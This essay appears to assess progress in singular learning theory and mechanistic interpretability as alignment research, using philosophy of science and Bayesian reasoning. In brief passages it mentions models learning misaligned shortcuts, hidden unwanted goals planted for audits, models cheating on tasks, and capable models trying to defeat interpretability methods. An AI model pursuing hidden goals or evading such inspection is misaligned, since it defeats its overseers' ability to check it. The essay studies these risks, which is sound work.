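# Judging progress in singular learning theory and mechanistic interpretability as alignment research

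## What are singular learning theory and mechanistic interpretability, and why are they called pre-paradigmatic?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its training data. The trained network can continue a text or recognise a face, but nobody has written down how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability and singular learning theory are two research programmes (lines of research that share assumptions, methods and a long-term aim) that try to explain how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained network apart and look for the computations inside it. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. Many parameter settings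 can fit the same data, and the theory concerns which of them a learner ends up with, and why.

Much of the interest in singular learning theory and mechanistic interpretability comes from AI alignment. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as the problem of getting an AI system to aim at what some human wants from it. Alignment researchers often call their field, including mechanistic interpretability, pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and roughly means that people in a field do not yet agree on its basic concepts, its methods or what would count as success.

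### Mechanistic interpretability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that Apollo Research compiled from the views of many contributors, describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to achieve definite scientific and engineering goals. Researchers study the network's parameters and its activations, the numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next layer. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

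*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses bracket matching as an example. A language model given the code "f(g(x" should eventually output two closing brackets, so it has to keep track of the nesting depth somewhere. Most current language models are transformers. Their main components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each word. A researcher might conjecture that one attention head gathers the open brackets and writes the depth along some direction, and that a later perceptron reads that direction and raises the probability of a closing bracket. If so, the depth is a feature, and the head and the perceptron form a circuit.

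To test the conjecture she *ablates* the head, replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and runs the model again. If the model now miscounts brackets but otherwise writes as before, the head matters for brackets in particular. If the writing falls apart, the head did something more general. If nothing changes, either the conjecture is wrong or another component does the same job in parallel. Even the first result, the most favourable, shows only that bracket matching depends on the head, which might just pass along a count that an earlier layer had made. And as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* points out, nobody has independent knowledge of the mechanism inside a pretrained language model to check a proposed circuit against.

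Early researchers hoped to find one feature per neuron. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, recounts how they instead found "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*: a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, if their activations are treated as a point in a plane and each feature is assigned a direction 120 degrees from the other two. When only A is present, a reading along A's direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −1/2, so ignoring negative values recovers the right answer. When A and B occur together, each reads at half strength. When all three occur at once, they cancel, and the activations are the same as for an input with no features. The scheme therefore works well only if features seldom coincide.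 It also means that neither neuron can be interpreted by itself, because each one's value changes with at least two features. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to split activations into many features, few of which are active at a time.

### Singular models and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory starts from a model's parameters. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who brought the theory into alignment research with several collaborators, explained this starting point to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Classical statistics deals with *regular* models. In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and a tiny change of the parameters in any direction changes the predictions too. Technically,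 the second condition means that the Fisher information, a matrix recording how steeply the predictions change in each direction, doesn't vanish in any direction. A straight line with a slope and an intercept is a regular model. Many textbook theorems rest on these conditions, including the theorem that estimates concentrate around the truth in a bell curve.

Neural networks violate these assumptions. In a network whose neurons pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A model is *singular* if its parameters can move in some directions without changing its function. Rescalings like this one exist almost everywhere in parameter space, and Murfet regards them as the boring part. The interesting part is that some solutions have many more of these directions than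 others.

Watanabe's volume law turns that freedom into a number. Write K(w) for the amount by which the loss at parameter setting w exceeds the minimum, and V(ε) for the volume of settings with K(w) < ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. The multiplicity m is a whole number. In simple cases it is usually 1, and the logarithm then drops out. In a regular model with d parameters, K looks like a sum of d squares near its minimum. The settings with K below ε then fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Murfet gives an example with ten parameters, only eight of which appear as squares in the loss. The other two can change without affecting the loss, so λ is 8/2 = 4 instead of 5. A solution with a lower λ is simpler because the data have to fix fewer things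 about it.

The smallest useful example has two parameters, u and v, and the loss K(u, v) = (u + v)². This is the loss if the model predicts y = (u + v)x, the true answer is always y = 0, and x has an average square of 1. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the predictions, so the Fisher information is zero in that direction. The loss is at its minimum everywhere on the line u + v = 0. The region where K < ε is a thin strip around this line, with u + v between −√ε and √ε. If u and v both run from −1 to 1, the strip's area is exactly 4√ε − ε. For small ε the first term dominates, so the area shrinks like ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. The regular loss u² + v², also with two parameters, gives a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.

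| ε | Area where (u + v)² < ε | Area where u² + v² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.0314 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0399 | 0.000314 |
| 0.000001 | 0.003999 | 0.00000314 |

Each time ε is cut by a factor of a hundred, the strip's area shrinks by a factor of about ten and the disc's by a factor of a hundred. By this measure, (u + v)² is a one-parameter problem with a superfluous parameter, and λ reflects this even if no one has spotted the redundancy beforehand.

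Counting squares would have given the same answer here, but it stops working when the minimum has corners or crossings, which are the cases for which Watanabe needed the general theory. If the model is y = u·v·x, the loss is u²v², and its minimum is a cross made of the two axes. From the centre of the cross, moving along either axis keeps the loss at zero, but moving along both at once raises it. The area with loss below ε is now 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is again 1/2, but the logarithm makes m equal to 2. The exponent also need not be half a whole number. For example, the one-parameter loss u⁴ gives λ = 1/4.

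A real network has many minima of different heights, so researchers measure volume only in a neighbourhood of the solution training reached. The result is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained ones.

### The free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters because of its role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings rather than choosing one. After n samples, the weight of a setting w is its prior weight times exp(−nℓₙ(w)), where ℓₙ(w) is the average loss on those samples. The weights in a region U sum to Zₙ(U), and the region's *free energy* is −log Zₙ(U), so a region with lower free energy has higher probability.

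A rough calculation shows where λ comes in. Take a region whose best setting is u. Settings whose loss exceeds that of u by much more than 1/n carry almost no weight, because the exponential crushes them. What is left is roughly the volume of settings within 1/n of the best, and by the volume law that volume is about (1/n)^λ. The total weight is then about exp(−nℓₙ(u)) · n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives

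free energy ≈ n · ℓₙ(u) + λ · log n.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state the formula with an error term of order log log n. The loss term grows in proportion to the sample size and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so the more accurate solution is eventually favored, though a simpler one may be favored at smaller sample sizes. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10, a complicated one has λ = 30, and the simple one's loss is higher by 0.01. At 10,000 samples, the simple solution's loss term is larger by 100, while the complicated one's complexity term is larger by 20 × log 10,000, or about 184, so the simple solution holds nearly all the probability. At 40,000 samples, the differences are 400 and 212, and the complicated solution holds nearly all of it.

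The changeover is abrupt. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds are about 80 to 1 for the simple solution at 19,300 samples and about 100 to 1 against it at 20,300. In singular learning theory, a *phase transition* is such a shift of the posterior (the learner's probability distribution over parameters) from one region to another. Many people also use the term loosely for any sudden change during training, which is a much weaker claim.

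It is an open question how far this carries over to actual networks, as Murfet acknowledged to Filan. The formula is asymptotic, so the terms it leaves out could blur or remove the transition at realistic sample sizes. Engineers also train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a single parameter setting to reduce the loss on small batches of data, rather than with Bayesian updating. Murfet describes the idea that training steps will play the role of samples in the theory as an unproven guess to check by experiment.

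### How the two programmes are supposed to help alignment

Mechanistic interpretability aims to make AI safer by letting people inspect a model's computation. Behavioural tests show what a system does only on the inputs that the testers thought of. Someone who could read the computation could monitor a system for dangerous reasoning, modify the mechanism responsible, or predict what the system will do in untested situations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* refers to these uses when it discusses greater assurance about AI behaviour. They all depend on whether the explanation is true of the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review, identifies a central difficulty in distinguishing explanations that reflect the model's computation from those that merely seem natural to human readers. It also found only limited use of the methods outside research.

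Singular learning theory approaches alignment through the training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that most current alignment methods, from fine-tuning on chosen examples to reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which people's preferences between answers steer the training), change what the model learns from rather than writing the desired behavior directly into its parameters. The data shape the loss landscape, which is the loss as a surface over all parameter settings. Training moves across that surface and produces an internal structure, which determines what the system does on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks can perform equally well in training but differ in that structure, in which case tests on familiar inputs will not tell them apart. The researchers propose to understand this process well enough to work through it in both directions. "Learning to read" would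 give interpretability a mathematical foundation, and "learning to write" would let engineers choose data to produce a given structure. *Patterning* (2026) addresses the writing part. It uses the learning coefficient to describe structure and *susceptibilities*, which measure how part of a network responds to a small change in the data distribution, to connect structure with data.

Suppose the simple solution in the worked example is a misaligned shortcut that satisfies the specification on most training inputs, and the complicated solution is what the designers wanted. The free energy formula then implies that a learner with finite data may settle on the shortcut, even if the intended behaviour fits the data best. The formula does not establish that the misaligned solution is simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support that premise with reasoning rather than measurement. They argue that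 human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases, and that a heuristic that skips them needs fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, but researchers would have to show it for any given system.

They also answer two objections. The first is that trial and error has worked so far and may keep working. They reply that engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but pushing the engines to extreme pressures killed people, and making them safe then required thermodynamics. The example supports the need for some theory when a technology leaves its normal range, but it gives no particular reason to think that singular learning theory will fill that role for neural networks. The second objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand as well as safety requires, which they concede is quite possible. They add that in reinforcement learning a model's actions affect the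 data it learns from next, so a theory built on a fixed supply of independent samples does not directly apply, and this kind of training has become steadily more important.

### Kuhn's pre-paradigm period

Kuhn set out his account of scientific change in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in the narrower of his two main senses, is a concrete achievement that later researchers take as their model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, researchers draw on such a model for new puzzles, ways of attacking them, and the standard for judging proposed solutions. Once they share such a model, they can do what Kuhn calls normal science, the detailed solving of puzzles whose general form everyone accepts.

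Before a field has a model of this kind, it has competing schools. Kuhn's example is optics before Newton. Some writers thought light was particles given off by objects, others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others thought it was an interaction between the medium and something the eye sends out. Each school focused on the phenomena its theory explained best. Writers had no shared assumptions to build on, so each started again from the foundations and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. Kuhn insists that these writers were scientists and made real discoveries, but he thinks that what they produced together was less than science.

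Alignment researchers recognise their own field in this description. Groups pursue agendas that share few concepts, each begins by explaining how it frames the problem, and some researchers admit to confusion about notions as basic as agency. In Kuhn's history of electricity, such a period ended when one school produced a result that outsiders could see was impressive, not when the rival schools negotiated a common vocabulary. That school thought of electricity as a fluid, so some of its members tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar then won over most of the others, although his theory still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

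### Does the label fit?

Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, argues that mechanistic interpretability was never pre-paradigmatic because it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of mind through simple neural networks. The field took from them the idea that networks represent things and can use the same neurons for several representations. It also took their methods. Neuroscientists were burning, cooling and stimulating brain tissue to see what depended on it long before anyone ablated an attention head. The field also inherited their idea of a worthwhile finding. One group reported a neuron in human brains that responds to Jennifer Aniston, another reported an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump, and both counted as the same kind of result.

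Sharkey sees smaller "waves" within that paradigm. The current one began around 2022 with superposition, and he thinks it is now in crisis. Researchers still have no satisfactory definition of a feature, the field's most basic object, and when they train a larger sparse autoencoder, one apparent feature often splits into several. Sharkey hopes to decompose a network's parameters instead of its activations, though he grants that the methods are not yet robust enough to prove that this works. Others cite such problems as signs that the field is immature, but Sharkey takes them as evidence that it already has a paradigm, because in Kuhn's scheme a crisis occurs only when an existing paradigm fails.

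Sharkey concedes, however, that computational neuroscience, from which he says the field inherits its paradigm, has made little progress in understanding brains. He also allows that someone could validly call the field pre-paradigmatic if they regard it as a branch of machine learning, where it has had to fight for recognition and for an agreed body of facts. Adam Shai, replying to the post, suspected that most people who use the word only mean that the field has no *good* paradigm yet. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what else Sharkey would call a field with no remotely satisfactory way to start on the parts that matter. When Shai asked what would follow for a working researcher, Sharkey doubted that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic had much bearing on what anyone should do.

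A year earlier, Daniel Tan had made a sharper version of the complaint in *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), arguing that the experiments may be sound but the concepts needed to interpret them may be missing. He recalls a thought experiment in which neuroscientists apply their usual methods to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, and fail to learn how it works by knocking out parts one at a time. He also imagines an observer who sees a quantity rise when a system gets warmer, and sometimes when two different gases mix, and concludes that the quantity must be polysemantic. The quantity is evidently entropy, which has a single meaning, but the observer lacks the concept. If some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are like this, superposition is the wrong explanation for them, and better tools for separating features would not help.

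In a 1970 postscript, Kuhn withdrew his suggestion that early schools have no paradigm. He now held that all scientific communities have one, and that its nature changes as a field matures. A mature paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution, and nearly guarantees that a clever enough researcher will succeed. Sharkey can therefore be right about the inheritance while the people he disagrees with are right about the condition of the field. "Pre-paradigmatic" fits interpretability in Kuhn's later sense, because researchers lack a shared standard for telling when they have solved a puzzle. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that the field has no accepted metrics for whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that methods still use incompatible measures of success, and that many have never been properly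 compared with simpler alternatives such as behavioural methods or random activations.

Singular learning theory, by contrast, has theorems, and nobody disputes that λ is 1/2 for (u + v)². But it is only one of several schools of thought about deep learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey by theorists outside the programme, describes its adherents as allies in the search for a mechanics of learning and notes that they use different tools from everyone else it lists.

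## What kinds of result should count as progress?

A theorem is the most certain result a research programme can produce, but by itself it shows very little about any actual network. Researchers can also offer a working measurement, an explanation of something already known, a confirmed novel prediction, an intervention that changes a network as predicted, a method that beats a simpler one, or a contribution to the safety of a system that people use. This list runs roughly from the results that show least about making AI safer to those that show most. Achieving a result later in the list doesn't imply the earlier ones, since a method can be useful to engineers even if its underlying theory is wrong.

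### Seven kinds of result

A theorem establishes that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but not that a trained network satisfies them. Mathematicians also sometimes overlook a premise altogether. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied this problem through a formula about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2, as it is for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his dialogue in which students attack a proof of the formula. One of their counterexamples is a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the sum is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The frame also breaks a step of the proof, so the students can save the formula by restricting it to solids without holes. A counterexample to the formula that satisfied every stated premise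 would be worse, because it would show that the proof had used a premise nobody had noticed.

Engineers don't train networks by Bayesian updating, so applying the free energy formula to a real network requires a further argument. Loose use of the term "phase transition" makes this easy to miss.

A working measurement gives consistent results when repeated, and correct results where the right answer is known. An estimator of the local learning coefficient (LLC) should return about 1/2 for the loss (u + v)² and about 1 for u² + v². If it does, researchers have some reason to trust it on a language model. They still have to find out whether the LLC matters for anything, and whether the estimate is just an indirect measure of something else. The loss falls during training and the weights usually change in size, so many quantities computed from the parameters will drift as well. If an LLC curve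 bends at an interesting moment, the obvious check is whether the loss curve bends there too.

Explaining a known result shows that a theory is compatible with the facts, and it may connect facts that had seemed unrelated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers called a consequence of a theory a "prediction" if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an "accommodation" if somebody had. The weakness of accommodation is that the theorist knows the answer in advance, and a theory that can explain either outcome gets no support from the one that happened. For example, a network might fit its training data and much later begin to do well on new data. Someone who believes that networks favour simple solutions can say that the network finally settled on a simple solution. If the network had never improved,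 the same person could have said that the simple solution was the one that generalised badly.

A confirmed prediction avoids this weakness only if it is novel in the right sense. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes distinguishes three ways a fact can be novel: nobody knew it when the theory was proposed, the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, or no other theory explains it. The most useful standard for the two programmes combines the last two in a slightly relaxed form. It requires that the theorist did not use the fact in building the theory, and that rival theories either do not predict the fact or make it unlikely. This standard can admit facts that have been known for years and exclude new discoveries that every theory would have led people to expect.

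Lakatos's favourite example was Halley's comet. Halley observed part of the comet's path, used Newton's mechanics to calculate the rest, and predicted its return more precisely than any rival theory could have. Even a success like that leaves some doubt about which assumption was responsible. Singular learning theory yields predictions about a real training run only with extra assumptions about how gradient descent behaves, and the predictions might succeed because of those assumptions alone. Researchers may also publish only the predictions that came true.

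An intervention tests an explanation by changing something inside the network. Ablating the attention head in the bracket-matching example is a weak test, because damaging a part often makes performance worse, and many wrong explanations would also predict miscounted brackets. It would be stronger evidence if increasing the supposed depth feature by one level added one extra closing bracket and left the rest of the text unchanged, because few wrong explanations predict an extra bracket. The experiment would still not show that the network normally uses the feature this way. A large change can put the activations into a state that no ordinary text produces, and another component might do most of the bracket counting when nobody intervenes.

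Beating a baseline shows that a method is worth using for a given task. Suppose researchers hide an unwanted goal in each of 100 models, and auditors using an interpretability tool find 80 of them. The tool would have proved useful if auditors who only questioned the models found 50, but not if they found 85. Even a win over the baseline would not show that the tool's "features" are the network's real units of computation. Researchers can also create an advantage by tuning their own method for months and the baseline for an afternoon, by choosing a task that suits the method, or by ignoring the extra compute it uses.

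A contribution to the safety of a deployed system comes closest to what alignment researchers want. To establish one, a developer would have to show that the method led to a decision, such as delaying a release or removing a dangerous behaviour, and that people would have been less safe without it. Merely running the method before a release shows neither. The absence of disasters is also weak evidence when disasters are rare. A model that does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 test conversations without doing it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written essays on how to solve the alignment problem, also points out that engineers can usually repeat a failed training run but may get no second attempt after an error in the argument that a powerful system is safe.

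### Three accounts of scientific progress

Whether all seven count as progress depends partly on how progress is defined. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) defines it as the discovery of novel facts, meaning facts that are improbable or even impossible according to earlier or rival theories. He assesses a series of theories rather than a single one. The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts some novel fact, and *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions are confirmed. If it fails on either count, it is degenerating, and he judges the programme to be in trouble.

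On Lakatos's view, a theory scientifically explains a known fact only if it also explains a new one. Accumulating similar cases doesn't count as progress. Someone who sees a white swan and concludes that all swans are white can predict only more white swans. By the same reasoning, finding a familiar circuit in an eleventh language model would add little unless there was reason to expect it to be missing.

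Larry Laudan, another philosopher of science, measured progress by the problems a theory solves. A theory solves an empirical problem if, together with the starting conditions, it logically implies a description of the puzzling facts (Laudan 1981, in *The Philosophy of Progress*). The theory doesn't have to be true. Ptolemy's astronomy had the sun going around the earth, but it still explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Laudan also treats clearing up conceptual problems as central to progress, whereas Karl Popper required theories to claim more about the observable world. Both of Laudan's measures favour an early programme, which may have removed confusions and explained known facts before it predicts anything.

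Problems are hard to count. "How does this model match brackets?" might be one problem, or a separate problem for each programming language and nesting depth, and researchers can raise a programme's score by dividing its problems more finely. As Noretta Koertge summarises the theory in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, theories are scored by the importance of the problems they solve as well as the number, but somebody then has to decide how important each problem is. Laudan admitted that he had no settled way to separate problems or weight them. Without one, supporters and critics of interpretability can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about how much progress the field has made.

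In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) states two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and the test must be *severe*, meaning that the hypothesis would very probably not have done so well if it were false. Severity concerns how thoroughly people have looked for a theory's faults, not how probable the theory is. The model passed the 10,000 test conversations above, but they were not a severe test, because a model with the dangerous behaviour would probably have passed too.

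Mayo's standard applies to every kind of result, because each comes with a claim that could be false. For an LLC estimator, the claim is that it measures λ, and the severe test is a set of cases where λ is known and a bad estimator would get it wrong. For a method that beats a baseline, the claim is that it performs better on this kind of task. Beating the baseline supports that claim, but it doesn't test the theory behind the method unless the method would probably have failed if the theory were false.

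None of the three philosophers was writing about neural networks, but their accounts have fairly clear consequences for the seven kinds of result.

| Result | Lakatos: novel facts | Laudan: problems solved | Mayo: severe tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Only if it leads to novel facts | Yes, if it clears up a conceptual problem | No evidence about networks until someone tests the premises |
| Working measurement | Not by itself | Yes, if it helps solve a problem | Yes, if a bad instrument would have failed the checks |
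| Explanation of a known fact | Only if a new fact comes with it | Yes | Only if the theory could easily have failed to fit |
| Confirmed novel prediction | Yes | Yes, as another solved problem | Yes, if success was unlikely for a false theory |
| Predicted effect of an intervention | Yes, if rivals make the effect unlikely | Yes | Yes, if wrong explanations predict something else |
| Win over a baseline | Only if the theory made the win a novel prediction | Only if it also solves an intellectual problem | Yes for the method's performance, not automatically for the theory |
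| Safer deployed system | As for a win over a baseline | As for a win over a baseline | Yes, if an unsafe system would probably have been caught |

The accounts disagree most about whether theorems and explanations of known facts count as progress, and these are the results a young theoretical programme can produce most easily. They agree that a precise prediction counts if rival theories make it unlikely, so such predictions are the best evidence either programme could offer for judging whether a theory is true. A practical success can matter more to someone deciding how to make a model safe tomorrow, but it is weaker evidence about whether the theory will still hold for a different kind of model.

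### How much should a result change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule quantifies the difference between weak and strong evidence. If we express our credence in a theory as odds relative to a rival, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose someone gives a theory a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. If the theory is true, there is a 0.9 probability that the LLC will change at some point during training. Many other theories also predict this, so say the probability is 0.6 under the rivals. Observing the change multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so they become 1.5 to 4 and the credence rises only to about 27%. Now suppose the theory instead predicts a drop of a particular size at a particular stage, again with probability 0.9, and the probability of that drop is 0.05 under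 the rivals. Observing the drop multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18, so they become 18 to 4 and the credence rises to about 82%. The second result is stronger evidence only because it is less likely under the rivals.

| Probability of the result under the rivals | Credence if the result appears | Credence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 3% |

Failure would count heavily against the theory in either case, because the theory had predicted that the result was very likely. It would take seven independent successes of the weaker kind to raise the credence to 81%, about where a single success of the stronger kind puts it. Seven experiments that share a model, a method and a research group are unlikely to be independent, so a long list of mild confirmations is often weaker evidence than it appears.

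The figure of 0.05 deserves the most suspicion. Suppose the researchers tried twenty independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of giving a striking result even if the theory is false, and reported the one that did. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The credence should then rise to between 26% and 28%, about as far as in the weak case. Readers can make this correction only if they know about all twenty attempts, not just the published success.

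Mayo makes a related complaint about Bayes factors, which are ratios like the 1.5 and the 18 above. A Bayes factor depends only on how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, so it is the same whether a researcher stated a hypothesis beforehand or constructed it afterwards to fit. One can always construct a hypothesis that makes the observed data certain. Bayesians usually reply that such a hypothesis should start with a very low credence. That is reasonable if people really do assign it a low credence, but this is hard to ensure when the same person adjusts the hypothesis and reports it.

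The usual remedy is to write predictions down before the experiment. Rubin (2025) argues that this helps less than its supporters think, because researchers often depart from the plan, and each departure raises the chance of a false success by an unknown amount. That is a good reason to look at what the researchers did as well as what they planned, but a plan still seems worth having, because it at least lets readers see that the researchers departed from it.

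Leaving out rival hypotheses causes a different error. Mayo discusses an example in which someone sees one white swan and compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all of them are black. The observation refutes the second hypothesis and so favours the first by an infinite factor, but the comparison leaves out alternatives such as 30% or 60%. Interpretability researchers run the same risk if they compare a proposed circuit only with a random set of components, because the circuit can easily outperform the random set and still be the wrong explanation.

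The same thing can happen in the numerical example. Of the 80% credence that doesn't go to the theory, suppose that 60 points belong to rivals that give the result a probability of 0.05, and 20 points belong to a rival that nobody considered and that gives it 0.9. The total probability of the result is now 0.18 + 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.39, and the theory's share is 0.18/0.39, or about 46% instead of the apparent 82%. Mayo directs her criticism at Bayes factor tests, not at Bayesian reasoning in general, and the example supports that distinction, because the calculation gives a sensible answer once the missing rival is included. But nobody can learn from the calculation alone that a rival is missing.

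### Can clarifying concepts count as progress?

Some alignment researchers think these standards are too demanding for early work. If a field lacks the right concepts, its first predictions will be about the wrong things, and scoring them will reward whoever picks the easiest things to predict. Tan's observer, for example, could make many accurate predictions without getting any closer to thermodynamics, because he would still lack the concept of entropy.

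The forum post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests judging an approach in such a field by whether it will open up lines of research that lead to better approaches, as well as by whether it is getting results now. Its author recalls asking the alignment researcher John Wentworth whether Wentworth's own approach, natural abstraction, was a good paradigm. Wentworth said that it wasn't, but that it would probably lead to a better one, and guessed that the field was perhaps three paradigms away from the right one. A commenter goes further and proposes judging scientific work by whether it brings the researcher closer to understanding what is happening.

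The learning coefficient, λ, is a conceptual advance that anyone can check. People had long spoken loosely of a model's "effective" number of parameters, and λ replaces that with a definite quantity. It was worth having before anyone measured it in a neural network, but a standard that counted only predictions as progress would exclude it.

But it is nearly impossible for a whole programme to fail if it is judged by its promise of better paradigms later. If an approach has produced nothing after five years, its supporters can say that the new paradigm needs ten. A researcher's feeling of growing understanding isn't a severe test either, since people on the wrong track often have the same feeling. Another commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* replies that an individual may choose ideas by asking what improves understanding, but that groups come to agree through solved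 problems. When somebody gets a thing to work, the others have to concede that it works, whatever they thought of the person's concepts. The commenter allows for exceptions but considers them uncommon. One is the Church–Turing thesis, which cleared up a widely shared confusion by identifying what a step-by-step procedure can compute with what a simple idealised machine can compute.

To explain why conceptual work is so difficult to judge, Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be evaluated. Some work is judged mainly by whether a number improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In what he calls normal science, people can run experiments or check the mathematics, and he thinks humanity has a good record of telling good from bad in such work. He puts much of alignment research in this group and calls it empirical alignment research. One of his examples is a study in which researchers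 altered features inside a language model to check their account of its reasoning. He regards formal methods as less central to alignment, but theorems such as Watanabe's can be checked in the same dependable way.

Conceptual research, as Carlsmith defines it, addresses questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle in time, so people can only think and argue about them. His main examples are philosophy and predicting the future, where disagreements last much longer than in the empirical sciences. Work can require a lot of thought without being conceptual research in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Alignment researchers do conceptual research when, for instance, they analyse the nature of agency or assess a plan for systems that don't exist yet.

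Both programmes address more than one type of question. The formal questions include whether the free energy formula follows from its premises, and the empirical ones include whether an ablation has the predicted effect. Other questions are at present largely conceptual, such as whether "feature" is the right basic concept, or whether a method that works on today's models will work on a much more capable one that might try to defeat it. A programme can do very well on the formal and empirical questions without settling the conceptual ones, which alignment often depends on.

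Carlsmith expects that safe superintelligence will require some conceptual work, and he does not conclude that people should avoid it. He observes that some ideas about deceptive AI systems were purely theoretical until models improved enough to test them. It therefore seems fair to ask researchers to say what would make their conceptual work testable. For example, they could accompany a new definition of "feature" with a case in which the old and new definitions imply different effects of an intervention, even if nobody can run the experiment for another two years. The work would still be hard to evaluate until then, but they would have committed themselves to a prediction.

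Laudan distinguishes between accepting a theory and pursuing it. He thinks sixteenth-century astronomers had good reason to work on Copernicus's theory but, given the evidence at the time, no good reason to accept it as the best account of the heavens. Similarly, a clearer concept can give researchers a reason to work on singular learning theory or mechanistic interpretability for some years. But a developer who wants to rely on either programme to declare a model safe needs results that the programme could have failed to get.

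## What did the programmes say in advance would show success or failure?

In July 2023, the researchers applying singular learning theory to alignment published a plan with a six-month test and a list of four ways their idea could fail. The nearest equivalents in mechanistic interpretability are less specific. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI made three general claims about neural networks but set no deadline for testing them. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a goal with a target date but did not specify a test for whether it had been met.

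### The 2023 plan

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) proposed studying a neural network as it develops during training, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually start from a finished network. The plan was to find the phase transitions in training one at a time and work out what each added to the network's structure. The working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge and computation emerges in phase transitions to organise its study around them. The proposal also conjectured that most of what people loosely called phase transitions in training were phase transitions in the strict, Bayesian sense.

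The planners knew this conjecture needed defending, because a training run follows a single parameter setting and physicists don't speak of phase transitions in a single particle. They argued that the shape of the loss landscape governs both how training proceeds and how the posterior shifts, so the two should be connected, though nobody had worked out the exact relationship.

They called their four ways to fail the "Axes of Failure":

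- *Too infrequent.* A few large structures form in phase transitions, but the network learns almost everything else gradually, with no discrete marker of the change.
- *Too frequent.* Transitions happen almost constantly in some part of the weights, and nobody can pick out the ones that matter.
- *Too large.* Many transitions involve most of the model, so researchers have to interpret the whole network again each time.
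- *Too isolated.* Important structures do form in transitions, but nobody can combine them into a quantitative account of the final model.

Experiments could in principle reveal any of these outcomes, but the planners attached no numbers to them. If 30% of a model's important structures formed in transitions, supporters and critics could disagree about whether that was enough, and about which structures were important. The planners discussed evidence on only one of the four conditions, "too large". Earlier experiments had found that networks can still learn well when training changes them in only a small number of directions, which suggests that learning is fairly local.

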